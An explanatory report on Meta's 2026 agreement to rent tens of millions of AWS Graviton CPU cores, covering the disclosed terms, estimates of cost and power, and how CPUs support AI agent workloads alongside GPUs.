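# Meta's 2026 agreement to run agentic AI on tens of millions of AWS Graviton cores

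## What did Meta and Amazon agree?

On 24 April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that it will rent tens of millions of Graviton cores. Graviton is a general-purpose processor that Amazon designs for its own data centres. Both companies linked the agreement to AI agents, which they expect to need a lot of general-purpose computing as well as specialised AI computing. An Amazon executive said the contract is worth billions of dollars over several years, but neither company has published a price.

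A central processing unit (CPU) is the chip that runs operating systems, databases, web servers and most other programs. A server CPU contains many cores, each of which runs its own stream of instructions, so one chip can run many programs at once. Graviton5, the fifth and newest generation of Amazon's processor, has 192 cores, and an operator can assign each one a different task, according to Stephen Nellis's Reuters report on the deal. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does a great many simple calculations at once. That suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so most large AI models run on GPUs or similar specialised chips. A CPU is far slower at that arithmetic but much better at programs with many decisions, where each step depends on the result of the last.

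An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling programs and acting on their results. An agent fixing a software bug might search the code, change a file, run the compiler, read the error message and try again. The model usually runs on GPUs, while the search and the compiler run on CPUs. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026), CPUs coordinate the GPUs and can also power the tools that an agent uses.

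When a company rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider buys, houses, powers and maintains them, and the customer pays by the hour or under a longer contract. The customer rents an instance, which may be a whole server or a virtual machine, a slice of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Several customers often share the same hardware without being able to see each other's work. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of its chips and AI models, described the attraction at a conference in September 2026: "You don't have to build a server and build a supply chain." According to the company's account of that talk, customers "just launch an instance" (Amazon, 2026).

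### The terms, and who stated them

The two official announcements contain few terms. Meta wrote that the "first deployment" will start with tens of millions of Graviton cores, with "flexibility to expand" as its AI capabilities grow, and that the agreement makes it one of the largest Graviton customers in the world. Amazon gave the same quantity and also said the deployment could expand. Neither company gave an exact starting number or an upper limit.

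The announcements are less specific about what the cores are for than their headlines suggest. Amazon listed real-time reasoning, code generation, search and the coordination of multi-step tasks as the CPU-heavy work that agents create. But it also wrote that the chips "will power various workloads at Meta, including supporting the company's AI efforts", which leaves room for Meta to use some of the cores for the ordinary computing behind services that reach billions of people. A few days later, in its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) mentioned only the CPU-intensive work behind Meta's "agentic AI efforts". Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented AWS, also mentioned only agents. Its announcement adds nothing to the public terms, but it confirms that the companies negotiated a contract, which lawyers from the firm's technology and intellectual property transactions team handled.

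AWS servers have dedicated hardware and software, called the Nitro System, that handles tasks such as managing virtual machines so that the CPU's cores are free for the customer. Amazon wrote in its announcement that Nitro allows "bare-metal" instances, which give the customer direct access to the server's hardware, and that Meta can run its own virtual machines on them. Meta could therefore rent whole servers and divide them up with its own software, much as it would in its own data centre.

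Almost all the other public details of the contract come from Nafea Bshara, an Amazon vice president and co-founder of Annapurna Labs, the chip company that Amazon bought in 2015 and that designs Graviton. Bshara told Reuters that the deal would span multiple years and be worth billions of dollars. Bloomberg's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon's Graviton Processors for AI* (2026), which also draws on an interview with Bshara, gives the same description and says the deal is to "rent hundreds of thousands" of chips. Quartz, a business news site, credits the broadcaster CNBC with reporting that the agreement runs for at least three years.

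The sources of some other details are less certain. *More Than Just GPUs* (2026), a digest of the story by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes to Bshara a term of three to five years, which is consistent with CNBC's minimum. It adds that most of the cores will be in the United States and that Meta will be among the five largest Graviton customers, but it does not say who first reported either point. The Next Web's *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal for Amazon Graviton5 chips* also puts most of the capacity in the United States. Both articles include other facts that Quartz traces to CNBC, so these details probably came from CNBC's interview too. The top-five ranking is consistent with the companies' own "one of the largest", though slightly more specific.

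Bshara also said that Meta picked Graviton5 "for price performance", meaning work done per dollar, although it had "access to so many options from the supply side", according to The Next Web. In the joint publicity, Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, called diversifying the company's sources of computing "a strategic imperative" and said that Graviton offered the performance and efficiency Meta needed at its scale, but did not mention price. The two explanations are compatible, but Bshara was speaking for the seller, and only Janardhan's explanation is on record from Meta. Diversification would be a reason to choose Graviton even if it were only as good as the alternatives.

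Reuters, Bloomberg and CNBC agree on the contract's length and rough value, but they all rely on Bshara, so their reports are not three separate confirmations. Having a single source matters less for these details because Bshara was in a position to know them and gave consistent answers to several newsrooms. Meta's announcement includes neither figure.

### Meta as an AWS customer before 2026

Meta, one of the world's largest builders of data centres, was already renting from its rival Amazon's cloud before this deal. Wallstreetcn dates the relationship to around 2016 and says that it had centred on core cloud services, groups of rented GPUs and a service called Amazon Bedrock. Quartz reports that Bshara told CNBC that Meta has rented Nvidia GPUs from AWS since 2017.

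Bedrock gives customers access over the internet to AI models from a range of companies, so they do not have to run the models themselves. Amazon describes Meta as a Bedrock customer "at scale", which is slightly surprising because Meta trains its own large models. The announcements do not name the models Meta uses through Bedrock or the products that depend on them. They also do not make clear whether Bedrock is part of the new contract or is mentioned only as background. Bshara, quoted in both announcements, mentions "data and inference services" alongside the chips (inference is running a trained model to produce output), which could mean either.

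Bshara told CNBC that Meta had used Graviton before, on a small scale. Meta had therefore at least tried adapting some of its software to Amazon's chips before it committed to tens of millions of cores. Software may need adapting because Graviton uses the instruction set (the basic operations a chip can perform) of Arm, a British chip designer, while most servers have long used x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD chips. Developers have to recompile a program for Arm, and sometimes change it, before it will run on Graviton.

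### Cores, chips and who owns them

Meta agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores, but some reports gave the figure in chips or CPUs. AWSInsider's *Meta Keeps Chipping Away, Pens New AWS Deal* (2026) reported "tens of millions" of Graviton chips, and the retail trade publication Chain Store Age reported the same number of Graviton5 CPUs. TechCrunch's *In another wild turn for AI chips, Meta signs deal* reported "millions" of chips. Pattanaik's *Meta adopts AWS Graviton chips to support advanced AI applications* (2026) correctly refers to cores in the body, but the subheading above that text refers to millions of chips.

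Quartz introduced an error when it corrected its article. In a note at the foot, it says that an earlier version misstated the deal and that Meta will deploy "tens of millions of AWS Graviton processors, not hundreds of thousands". The earlier figure was right for chips. The corrected article's own figures support it, since the second paragraph, following CNBC, refers to tens of millions of *cores*, and a later paragraph says each chip has 192 cores.

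Bloomberg's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips and the companies' figure of "tens of millions" of cores describe the same deal. Each Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, so 200,000 chips would hold 38.4 million. Ten million chips would hold 1.92 billion cores, around a hundred times what the companies announced. CNBC also used the chip figure, in a headline reproduced by the news aggregator behind ModernAction's *Meta Signs Deal to Utilize Amazon's Graviton Chips for AI* (2026), and Wallstreetcn reports both numbers correctly.

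The slip is understandable because people use "processor" for both chips and cores, and Amazon's announcement opens with an agreement to deploy "Graviton processors at scale" before giving the number in cores. Cores are also a more natural measure for a cloud provider, which can rent out part of a chip, and counting them gives a much larger headline number.

A second misunderstanding is that Meta bought the cores, when it is renting them from Amazon, which is still acting as a cloud provider. TechRadar's *'Tens of millions of Graviton cores'* states that Meta is not taking delivery of processors for its own data centres, and that the rent also covers power, floor space, networking and AWS's management tools. The Next Web likewise calls the deal a cloud contract and places the chips in AWS data centres, and Bloomberg, after talking to Bshara, used the word "rent". Other descriptions suggest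 a purchase. Meta wrote of bringing the cores "into Meta's compute portfolio", AWSInsider contrasted Amazon's former role as Meta's cloud provider with a new one as its chip supplier, and Wallstreetcn calls the contract a "chip procurement agreement" in one sentence and a lease in another.

In April 2026, Amazon did not sell its processors to other companies, which could use them only through AWS. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) reported on 4 December, in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, that Amazon now plans to sell chips to outside buyers, beginning in 2027 with Trainium3, an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic). They argue that Amazon could make a good case for selling Graviton too. If it does, Meta might one day buy the chips outright, but that would be a different deal from the one the companies announced.

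### What remains undisclosed

The most obvious omission is the exact price. "Billions of dollars" over three years or more could describe one contract or another several times its size, and without an exact number of cores, nobody outside the two companies can work out what Meta pays for each. The announcements also omit how much Meta must pay if it uses less than it reserved, and they leave unclear what "flexibility to expand" means. It might be a right to more cores at an agreed price, with Amazon bound to supply them, or only a shared hope. The difference would matter a good deal if CPU prices were rising with demand, as Intel was saying that year, according to a Reuters report on the deal.

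Neither company has given a delivery schedule. Graviton5 was not yet on general sale when they signed. Amazon had unveiled it in December 2025, and The Next Web described its first instances, called M9g, as still in preview. They launched in June 2026, according to *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026). Meta may have started earlier, since a cloud provider can let a large customer in before the public launch, but it is unlikely that tens of millions of cores were running in April. The only public information on location is "mostly the United States", with no list of sites. It is also not known how the cores are divided between agents, other AI work and the everyday running of Meta's apps, so the total should not be taken as a measure of what Meta's agents need.

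No later figure for the number of cores in service, and no announcement of an expansion, had come to light by early December 2026. An obvious occasion for either was re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, where its chief executive, Matt Garman, gave a keynote on 1 December. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he talked about new Nvidia servers, a faster Nitro card and the progress of Trainium4, but it does not mention Meta's Graviton cores.

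## How large is the deal in chips, electricity and money?

If Meta rents 40 million cores for three years, it would use about 208,000 chips, which would draw very roughly 90 to 180 megawatts at full load. Each $10 billion of contract value would work out to about one cent per core per hour, a fifth of Amazon's list price. The number of cores per chip and the list price are public. The 40 million is an assumption, close to the smallest number that fits both the companies' "tens of millions" of cores and Bloomberg's "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The power figure is an estimate based on similar processors.

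### Chips

"Tens of millions" of cores should mean at least 20 million. Amazon's *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* (2025) gives 192 cores per chip, so 20 million cores would need about 104,000 chips. Fifty million would need about 260,000, and 90 million about 469,000.

Bloomberg put the deal at "hundreds of thousands" of chips. If that means at least 200,000, the minimum rises to about 38 million cores. The total could be lower, because people sometimes use the phrase for anything above 100,000.

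It also depends on every chip being a Graviton5. Reuters named that generation, but ServeTheHome's *Meta Buys Tens of Millions of AWS Graviton Arm Cores* points out that the release gave the quantity in "Graviton cores" without specifying the generation. The previous generation, Graviton4, has 96 cores per chip. If all of Meta's cores were Graviton4, 40 million would take about 417,000 chips, and Bloomberg's 200,000 chips would have only about 19 million cores. An all-Graviton4 deal is unlikely because Amazon promoted Graviton5 so heavily in the announcement, but a mixture is possible.

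*CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) reports that Intel shipped more than 100 million of its Xeon Scalable server CPUs in the five years before November 2022. That is about 20 million a year, so 208,000 chips would be only 1% of a year's shipments. But server chips have far more cores than they used to. The largest mainstream Xeon of 2017 had 28, so supplying 40 million cores would have taken 1.4 million of them, or 7% of a year's shipments.

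Graviton uses Arm's Neoverse core designs. Wong and Patel put the number of Neoverse cores ever deployed in data centres at over a billion as of February 2026. Forty million would be around 4% of that, which is a lot for one customer's contract.

The Graviton deal may account for a minority of the CPUs that Meta is adding. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) reports on an expanded partnership between Meta and AMD, and its headline refers to "millions" of EPYC CPUs, AMD's server processors. If that figure is in chips, it is several times the size of the Graviton deal.

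### Money

The value of the contract should be roughly:

**cores × list price per core-hour × 8,760 hours in a year × years × (1 − discount)**

AWS prices its servers by the virtual CPU, or vCPU. On many Intel and AMD servers, a vCPU is half a core, because each core can run two streams of instructions, or threads, at once and AWS counts each thread as a vCPU. AWS does not enable this feature on Graviton, according to a company expert on the support forum AWS re:Post. The Japanese consultancy Classmethod reports in *EC2 M9g instances (Graviton5) are now GA* (2026) that the operating system on a Graviton5 server showed one thread per core, so one vCPU on Graviton5 is one physical core.

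Classmethod also retrieved the prices from AWS's pricing service on 11 June 2026. M9g, the general-purpose Graviton5 instance, cost $0.04892 per vCPU-hour in Northern Virginia. The largest size cost $9.39 an hour, as did its bare-metal version. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g Instances* shows that the largest size has 192 vCPUs, the same number as a whole chip, and 768 GiB of memory. These prices are 9% higher than those of the Graviton4 equivalents. Amazon advertises up to 25% more performance, so a customer would get at most about 15% more work per dollar.

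The price also depends on the amount of memory. M9g has 4 GiB per core. In September, the version with 2 GiB per core cost 4.3 cents per vCPU-hour and the version with 8 GiB cost 6.4 cents, according to Classmethod's *EC2 R9g instances (Graviton5) became GA* (2026). Neither company has disclosed which type Meta is renting, so M9g is only a reasonable middle case.

Running forty million cores for three years takes about 1.05 trillion core-hours, which would cost $51 billion at the M9g list price. That is about the same as the $50 billion that The Next Web reports Meta committed to Nvidia in February 2026. An Amazon executive would be unlikely to describe a contract of that size as worth "billions", so Meta is almost certainly paying far less than the list price of three full years of use.

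Large customers rarely pay list price. AWS offers public discounts to anyone who commits to a fixed level of spending for one or three years. Holori's *AWS m9g.xlarge Price*, a third-party price tracker, showed in July 2026 that a three-year commitment with nothing paid upfront cut the M9g price by 49%, or by 55% if the customer also committed to that family of instances. At the larger discount, a core-hour costs about 2.2 cents. Forty million cores would still cost $23 billion over three years, and 20 million would cost nearly $12 billion.

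The table shows the average price per core-hour implied by the contract's value, assuming all the cores run for three full years. Discounts from the M9g list price are in brackets.

| Contract value | 20 million cores | 40 million cores | 90 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.95¢ (81%) | 0.48¢ (90%) | 0.21¢ (96%) |
| $10 billion | 1.90¢ (61%) | 0.95¢ (81%) | 0.42¢ (91%) |
| $20 billion | 3.81¢ (22%) | 1.90¢ (61%) | 0.85¢ (83%) |

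For most of these combinations, Meta would need a much better discount than the public one. It may well have negotiated one, since the public discounts are open to customers that rent a few servers, while Meta is promising to use hundreds of thousands of chips for years. But some of the prices in the table look unrealistically low. A $5 billion contract for 40 million cores would bring Amazon $24,000 per chip over three years, which has to cover the processor, its memory, its share of the server and hosting. Amazon does not publish those costs, but $24,000 is a small sum to cover them, especially if the chip comes with 768 GiB of memory.

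A gradual start is another explanation that doesn't require an extraordinary discount. If AWS added the cores at an even pace over the three years, Meta would use half as many core-hours as it would with all of them running from the start. At the public three-year discount, 40 million cores would then cost about $11.7 billion, and 20 million about $5.8 billion. Both are close to what people usually mean by "billions". Some delay is likely, since Graviton5 was not yet on general sale when the companies signed.

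The saving disappears if Meta pays for each batch of cores for three years from the day it enters service, because every core then runs for the full term. A longer contract makes the low prices harder to explain, since $10 billion over five years would pay only 0.57 cents per core-hour for 40 million cores in constant use. The most plausible explanation is some combination of a slow start and a discount at least as good as the public one. If Meta is renting 40 million cores, the total is then probably around $10 billion or somewhat more.

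### Electricity

AWS has not published a power figure for Graviton5, and Tom's Hardware describes the company as "intentionally opaque" about the chip's specifications. Any estimate has to be based on similar processors. The closest is the AGI CPU, a server chip that Arm began selling under its own name in 2026. It uses the same Neoverse V3 core design as Graviton5 and runs at nearly the same speed. According to TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance*, both chips are made with the same generation of manufacturing technology.

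Arm rates its 136-core AGI CPU at 300 watts, or 2.2 watts per core. At that rate, a 192-core Graviton5 would draw about 424 watts, and 40 million cores would draw about 88 megawatts for the processors alone. Arm fits 60 AGI CPUs, with 8,160 cores in all, into a 36-kilowatt rack, or 4.4 watts per core. About half of that is for memory, networking, fans and some spare capacity. A liquid-cooled design that HotHardware describes runs 336 of the chips on 200 kilowatts, which is almost exactly the same power per core.

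Other manufacturers' chips give a similar range. TrendForce lists two planned Intel processors, Clearwater Forest with 288 cores at about 450 watts and Diamond Rapids with 256 cores at up to 650 watts. AMD reports 619 watts at maximum load and 298 watts when idle for its 192-core EPYC 9965. The high idle figure suggests that AMD measured a whole server.

| Comparison | Cores | Maximum power | Watts per core | 40 million cores |
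|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Clearwater Forest | 288 | 450 W | 1.6 | 63 MW |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 300 W | 2.2 | 88 MW |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | 256 | 650 W | 2.5 | 102 MW |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 619 W | 3.2 | 129 MW |
| Full rack of Arm AGI CPUs | 8,160 | 36 kW | 4.4 | 176 MW |

Graviton5 may be towards the lower end of the range. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon designed the older Graviton3 to use a third to a quarter of the 350 to 400 watts that rival chips were approaching. Graviton3 has 64 cores, so that is about 1.4 to 2.1 watts per core. Graviton5 has three times as many cores, and they are larger and faster, so the Graviton3 figure is weak evidence of how much power Graviton5 uses per core.

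A fair estimate of peak power for 40 million cores is therefore around 90 megawatts for the chips and up to about 175 for everything in the racks, plus cooling for the buildings. Average consumption would be lower because servers are seldom all busy at once, and AMD's idle figure is about half its maximum. At Arm's density, the cores would fill about 4,900 racks.

This is a large amount of electricity for CPUs alone. At a "Fairwater" site that Microsoft built for OpenAI, a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports 295 megawatts of GPUs, according to Wong and Patel. Meta's Graviton cores could draw as much power as three or four such buildings. But they are a small part of Meta's plans. The Next Web puts Prometheus, the GPU cluster that Meta is building in Ohio, at one gigawatt, and Meta's February agreement with AMD at six gigawatts of GPUs.

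Electricity also has little effect on the price. At 4.4 watts per core, a chip running at full load for three years would use about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1,600 at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Amazon would receive $48,000 per chip from a $10 billion contract for 40 million cores. Most of that must go on hardware, buildings, staff and Amazon's profit.

### The unknown that matters most

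Knowing the exact number of cores would narrow the estimates more than any other missing figure, because the chips, electricity and cost all rise in proportion to it. Each is 4.5 times larger at 90 million cores than at 20 million. By comparison, the power per core is uncertain by a factor of two or three, and a five-year term would cost two-thirds more than a three-year one. The contract's value is even vaguer than the core count, since "billions" could mean $3 billion or $20 billion, but it affects only the estimate of what Meta pays per core, not how much computing it gets.

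## What do CPUs do when an AI agent works?

When an agent fixes a failing test, GPUs run the model and CPUs do nearly everything else. The CPUs prepare the text, keep the GPUs supplied with work, run the search, the compiler and the tests, and save the results. Some of this has to happen on CPUs inside the GPU servers. The rest can run on separate machines, even in another city, so Meta could move that work to rented Graviton cores.

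### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "find and fix the failing test in this code". The request first reaches the harness, an ordinary program that runs the agent's loop. The agent needs a harness because a language model only produces text and cannot open a file or run a command. The harness adds instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the company that runs the model.

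Before GPUs can start on a request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, servers with ordinary CPUs check who sent it, apply usage limits and split the text into tokens, the numbered pieces of words that a model takes as input. This account comes from ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which is based on interviews with OpenAI engineers.

Splitting text into tokens is simple work, but an agent creates a lot of it because the conversation goes back to the model at every step. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, point out that two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, tokenise the whole conversation again at each step, while the GPUs can reuse most of their earlier calculations. With long conversations and many simultaneous requests, tokenising accounted for up to about 80% of the wait for the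 model's first new token. OpenAI avoids most of the repetition by keeping the tokenised conversation in memory and tokenising only the new text.

A router, also running on CPUs, then chooses a GPU server. The server that handled the previous step still holds the model's intermediate results for this conversation, called the KV cache. Any other server would have to recalculate them, but the previous server may be busy, so the router weighs the recalculation against the wait. Inside the chosen server, a scheduling program on the CPU groups the request with other users' requests, and the GPUs process them together.

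GPUs also depend on a CPU to launch their operations. After every token, the CPU has to check whether the model has finished or asked for a tool, and then start the next step. If the CPU is late, the GPUs sit idle. When eight GPUs share one model, a one-millisecond delay in launching work on one of them holds up the other seven. Chung and colleagues found that giving servers plenty of CPU cores, rather than barely enough, cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.5 to 7 with the same GPUs.

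The model's first output will probably be a tool call, such as a request to search the code for the name of the failing test. A tool call is text in an agreed format. CPUs turn the tokens back into text, and the harness recognises the call, checks that the agent has permission and runs the search. Until the result comes back, the GPUs can work for other users, but this developer's conversation still takes up space in their memory with its KV cache. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the cache at about 10.7 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a conversation of 32,000 tokens. The operator can delete the cache to make room, but then the GPUs have to rebuild it at the next step.

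Code written by a model may be faulty or harmful, so cloud operators run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the server's kernel (the core of its operating system), so one flaw in that kernel could expose every customer on the machine. Services such as AWS Lambda therefore use small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, as *Aquifer* (2026) explains.

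Starting a sandbox can take longer than the work inside it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container with three large Python packages on a server that had no copy of it. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the packages. Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, with one package already loaded, took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Starting a sandbox only when the model first asks for one can also save time. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60% when Anthropic did this in its hosted agent service.

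The search, the compiler and the tests then run on the sandbox's CPU cores. Most tool calls are short. In the production data that Guo and colleagues cite, the median file operation took 45 milliseconds and the median code execution took 180 milliseconds, but one code execution in a hundred took 28 seconds or more. Memory use is also uneven. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical sandbox needed about 0.8 gigabytes at its peak, while one needed 28 gigabytes during compilation and testing.

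The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which might then generate tool calls to edit a file and run the test again. If the KV cache is still available, the GPUs process only the new text. Guo and colleagues report that most tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, take 5 to 30 rounds. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user.

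CPUs also save the agent's state as it works. The system can recreate a lost KV cache, but not a lost record of the conversation or the files the agent has changed. Anthropic stores the record outside the harness and the sandbox, so if the harness crashes, a new one can continue from the last recorded event.

An agent may hold this state for hours while doing nothing. Chang and colleagues analysed one day's records of 35,037 sessions from a coding agent in commercial use. The median session ran the model or a tool for only 20% of its lifetime and spent the rest waiting, for example for a person to approve a step, but its sandbox stayed reserved throughout. In a separate test, they moved sandboxes out of memory whenever the model took a long time to respond. This cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6, and tasks took at most 0.5% longer. A company running millions of agents therefore doesn't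 need to reserve a core permanently for each one, if it can pause and resume them quickly.

A single chatbot reply needs far less of this work. If the developer had only asked what an error message meant, CPUs would have tokenised the question, scheduled it, launched the GPU operations and turned the answer back into text. They would not have had to run a sandbox or tests, or save changed files. The CPU in the GPU server still does some work for every token of the reply, so an agent mainly adds repetition and tool use. The two overlap, since many chatbots now search the web or run code for some questions.

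Faster models make the time spent on CPUs more noticeable. Yu and Nathan (2026) write in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that earlier OpenAI models produced about 65 tokens a second, slowly enough that users didn't notice the time CPUs spent handling requests. A newer coding model produced about 1,000 a second on Cerebras accelerators, which left users waiting for the CPUs. OpenAI made agent loops up to 40% faster, largely by keeping a connection open between steps and no longer reprocessing the whole conversation.

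### Why GPUs don't run the tests as well

When a neural network multiplies tables of numbers, each number in the result can be calculated independently, so thousands of arithmetic units can follow the same instructions at once on different data. GPUs run their threads in groups for this reason. If threads in the same group need to take different branches of a program, the GPU usually runs the branches one after another, and the threads that aren't on the current branch wait.

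A compiler branches constantly as it reads each symbol, identifies its kind, looks it up and decides what to do next. CPU cores suit this work because they have circuits that predict which branch a program will take, and large caches that keep recently used data close by. They also suit databases, because a search often has to read one record to locate the next. The operating system, which runs on the CPU, controls files and network connections.

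Some tasks can run on either CPUs or GPUs. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) describes one system that moves tokenising between the two, and another that chooses a processor for each AI-based tool. But most compilers, databases and test suites are written for CPUs, and developers would have to redesign much of that software for it to run well on a GPU.

### Host CPUs and standalone CPUs

The host CPU sits in the same server as the GPUs and keeps them supplied with work. Chung and colleagues tested servers with 64 CPU cores for eight GPUs, and they warn that having fewer than about four to eight cores per GPU can slow a model down. Extra host cores cost little compared with the GPUs. At the AWS prices they quote, adding 16 virtual CPUs to a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs would raise its hourly cost of $55.04 by about 1.5%.

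A standalone CPU server, which has no GPUs, can run harnesses, sandboxes, databases and the software that receives requests. Meta's Graviton cores are in AWS data centres, so they cannot be the host CPUs for GPUs in Meta's own buildings. Tokenising can run on either host or standalone CPUs. vLLM does it in the GPU server, while OpenAI does it in the separate layer that receives requests.

Some explanations of the deal confuse the host CPUs inside GPU servers with separate CPU servers like the ones Meta is renting. In Network World's *Meta's compute grab continues* (2026), the analyst Matt Kimball describes the CPU as a "control plane" that handles orchestration, manages memory and schedules work across accelerators. Much of that is the host CPU's job, and renting Graviton servers would do little for a GPU server that is short of host cores. Kimball also says Graviton suits the parts of an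 agent's work that need no accelerator but have to run continuously, which fits the deal better.

### What can run in a distant data centre?

The answer depends mostly on how often a step has to exchange data with the GPUs.

| Work | Exchanges with the GPUs | Can it be far away? |
|---|---|---|
| Launching GPU operations | At least once per token | No, it belongs in the same server |
| Checking and tokenising requests | Once per model call | Yes, with a short delay |
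| Running the harness | Once per model call | Yes |
| Searching code, compiling and testing | Once per tool call, through the harness | Yes |
| Saving files and conversation records | Seldom | Yes |

Suppose a message takes 60 milliseconds to travel to the other data centre and back, roughly the delay between the east and west coasts of the United States. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) measured 1.8 to 2.2 round trips for each tool call that its software sent to another machine. Each call would then take about 110 to 130 milliseconds longer. The longest coding tasks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 37 rounds and 95 seconds. With one tool call per round, distance would add four to five seconds to such a task, or about 5%.

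The same 60-millisecond delay at every token would be much worse. A model that produces 65 tokens a second takes about 15 milliseconds for each one, so the delay would cut its speed to 13 tokens a second. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports speeds for a related system, in which a local machine and a cloud GPU each ran part of a model. The system produced 11 to 17 tokens a second with round trips of 80 to 100 milliseconds, but only 1.2 with round trips of 200 to 400 milliseconds.

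Codex's harness and tools can run on the developer's own computer while the model runs in OpenAI's data centres. A harness doesn't need a powerful machine. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), a complete agent loop ran with one CPU and 512 megabytes of memory, both in the cloud and on a device running OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. The model ran remotely in both cases.

However, tools that exchange a lot of data should run close together. Chang and colleagues tested a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. When its language model, its database and the smaller model that prepares text for searching ran on separate servers, network traffic took up to 67.5% of the total time. Putting the database and the smaller model on one server made the system 2.8 to 4.5 times faster. Meta could therefore run an agent's tests in an AWS data centre without much trouble,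 but it would want the agent's files and databases there too.

### Is the work on Amazon's list "CPU-intensive"?

The description fits some of the four kinds of work that Amazon listed much better than others.

The claim of heavy CPU use fits reasoning worst. A large model reasons by generating tokens, normally on accelerators. Host CPUs assist with every token, and standalone CPUs run any tools the model calls, but neither does most of the calculation. Code generation is similar if it only means writing code, but an agent that also compiles and tests its code needs a lot of CPU time, so the claim is reasonable for coding agents as a whole.

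How much CPU an agent needs for **search** depends on who runs the search. In tests by Choi and colleagues, agents that searched the web spent much of their time waiting for other companies' servers. On average, they used about a sixth as much CPU as agents that searched documents on their own machine, and coding agents fell in between. Web searches run on the search provider's processors, so Meta would need many more CPUs if it ran the search index itself.

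**Orchestration** can mean deciding what to do next or carrying out that decision. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents in which the language model decides from those in which ordinary program code does. When the model decides, the decision is GPU work. Carrying it out involves assembling the prompt, passing on tool calls, collecting results and coordinating several agents. CPUs do all of this, but it is light work for each agent. Choi and colleagues found that the orchestrating program generally caused no noticeable bottleneck, so it would need many cores only because Meta runs so many agents. The programs that an orchestrator starts are usually far more demanding.

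Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, referred more carefully to "the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI", which covers sandboxes, databases and harnesses without implying that the model itself runs on CPUs.

### Can CPUs run the model too?

CPUs can also run the AI model itself, and Bloomberg lists generating responses to queries among the uses of chips like Graviton, but they are slower at it than GPUs. To produce a token, a processor has to read nearly all the parameters of a conventional model from memory. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 70 billion of them occupies 70 gigabytes. A server CPU that reads 500 gigabytes a second could then produce at most about seven tokens a second for one user. Nvidia's H200 GPU reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 69. GPUs also have far more arithmetic capacity, so they can serve many users each time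 they read the parameters.

The same CPU could run a model with 8 billion parameters at about 60 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. CPUs are also practical for smaller models that sort messages, detect spam or prepare text for searching, especially when there are too few requests to keep a GPU busy. But even modest language models usually run on GPUs when speed matters. Raj and colleagues, two of whom work for the CPU maker Intel, studied agents to show the importance of CPUs, but they still ran their language models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, on GPUs. Neither Meta nor Amazon has announced that Meta will run its language models on the Graviton cores.

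## How much of an agent's work falls on the CPU?

In published tests, tools took 2% to 90% of an agent's running time, and about 18% to 40% for most coding agents. But coding agents kept only about 8% to 22% of one core busy on average, because tools often wait for a disk or a website and an agent's cores do little while the model generates text. At that rate, 100 million ten-minute agent sessions a day would need well under a million cores. An operator would need tens of millions of cores only if it ran far more agents, gave them much longer tasks, or reserved cores that mostly sat idle.

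### How long do the tools take?

The CPU takes the largest share of the time when an agent's tools do a lot of computation. Raj and colleagues timed five agents on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. One agent answered questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of documents, using an exact search that compares the question with every entry. This search ran on the CPU and took 81% to 83% of the time on the first machine and up to 89% on the second. Another agent solved maths problems with an online calculator. The model took about 88% of that agent's time on the first machine, because the calculations needed little work.

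Whether the tool or the model takes longer can depend on the input. Raj and colleagues also tested a chemistry agent that calculates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. With large molecules, the calculation took 85% of the time on the first machine. With medium-sized ones, the model took 58%.

Chang and colleagues tested ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the desktop sandbox. An agent that carried out machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments, but much of that time was probably not CPU work because its sandboxes had GPUs.

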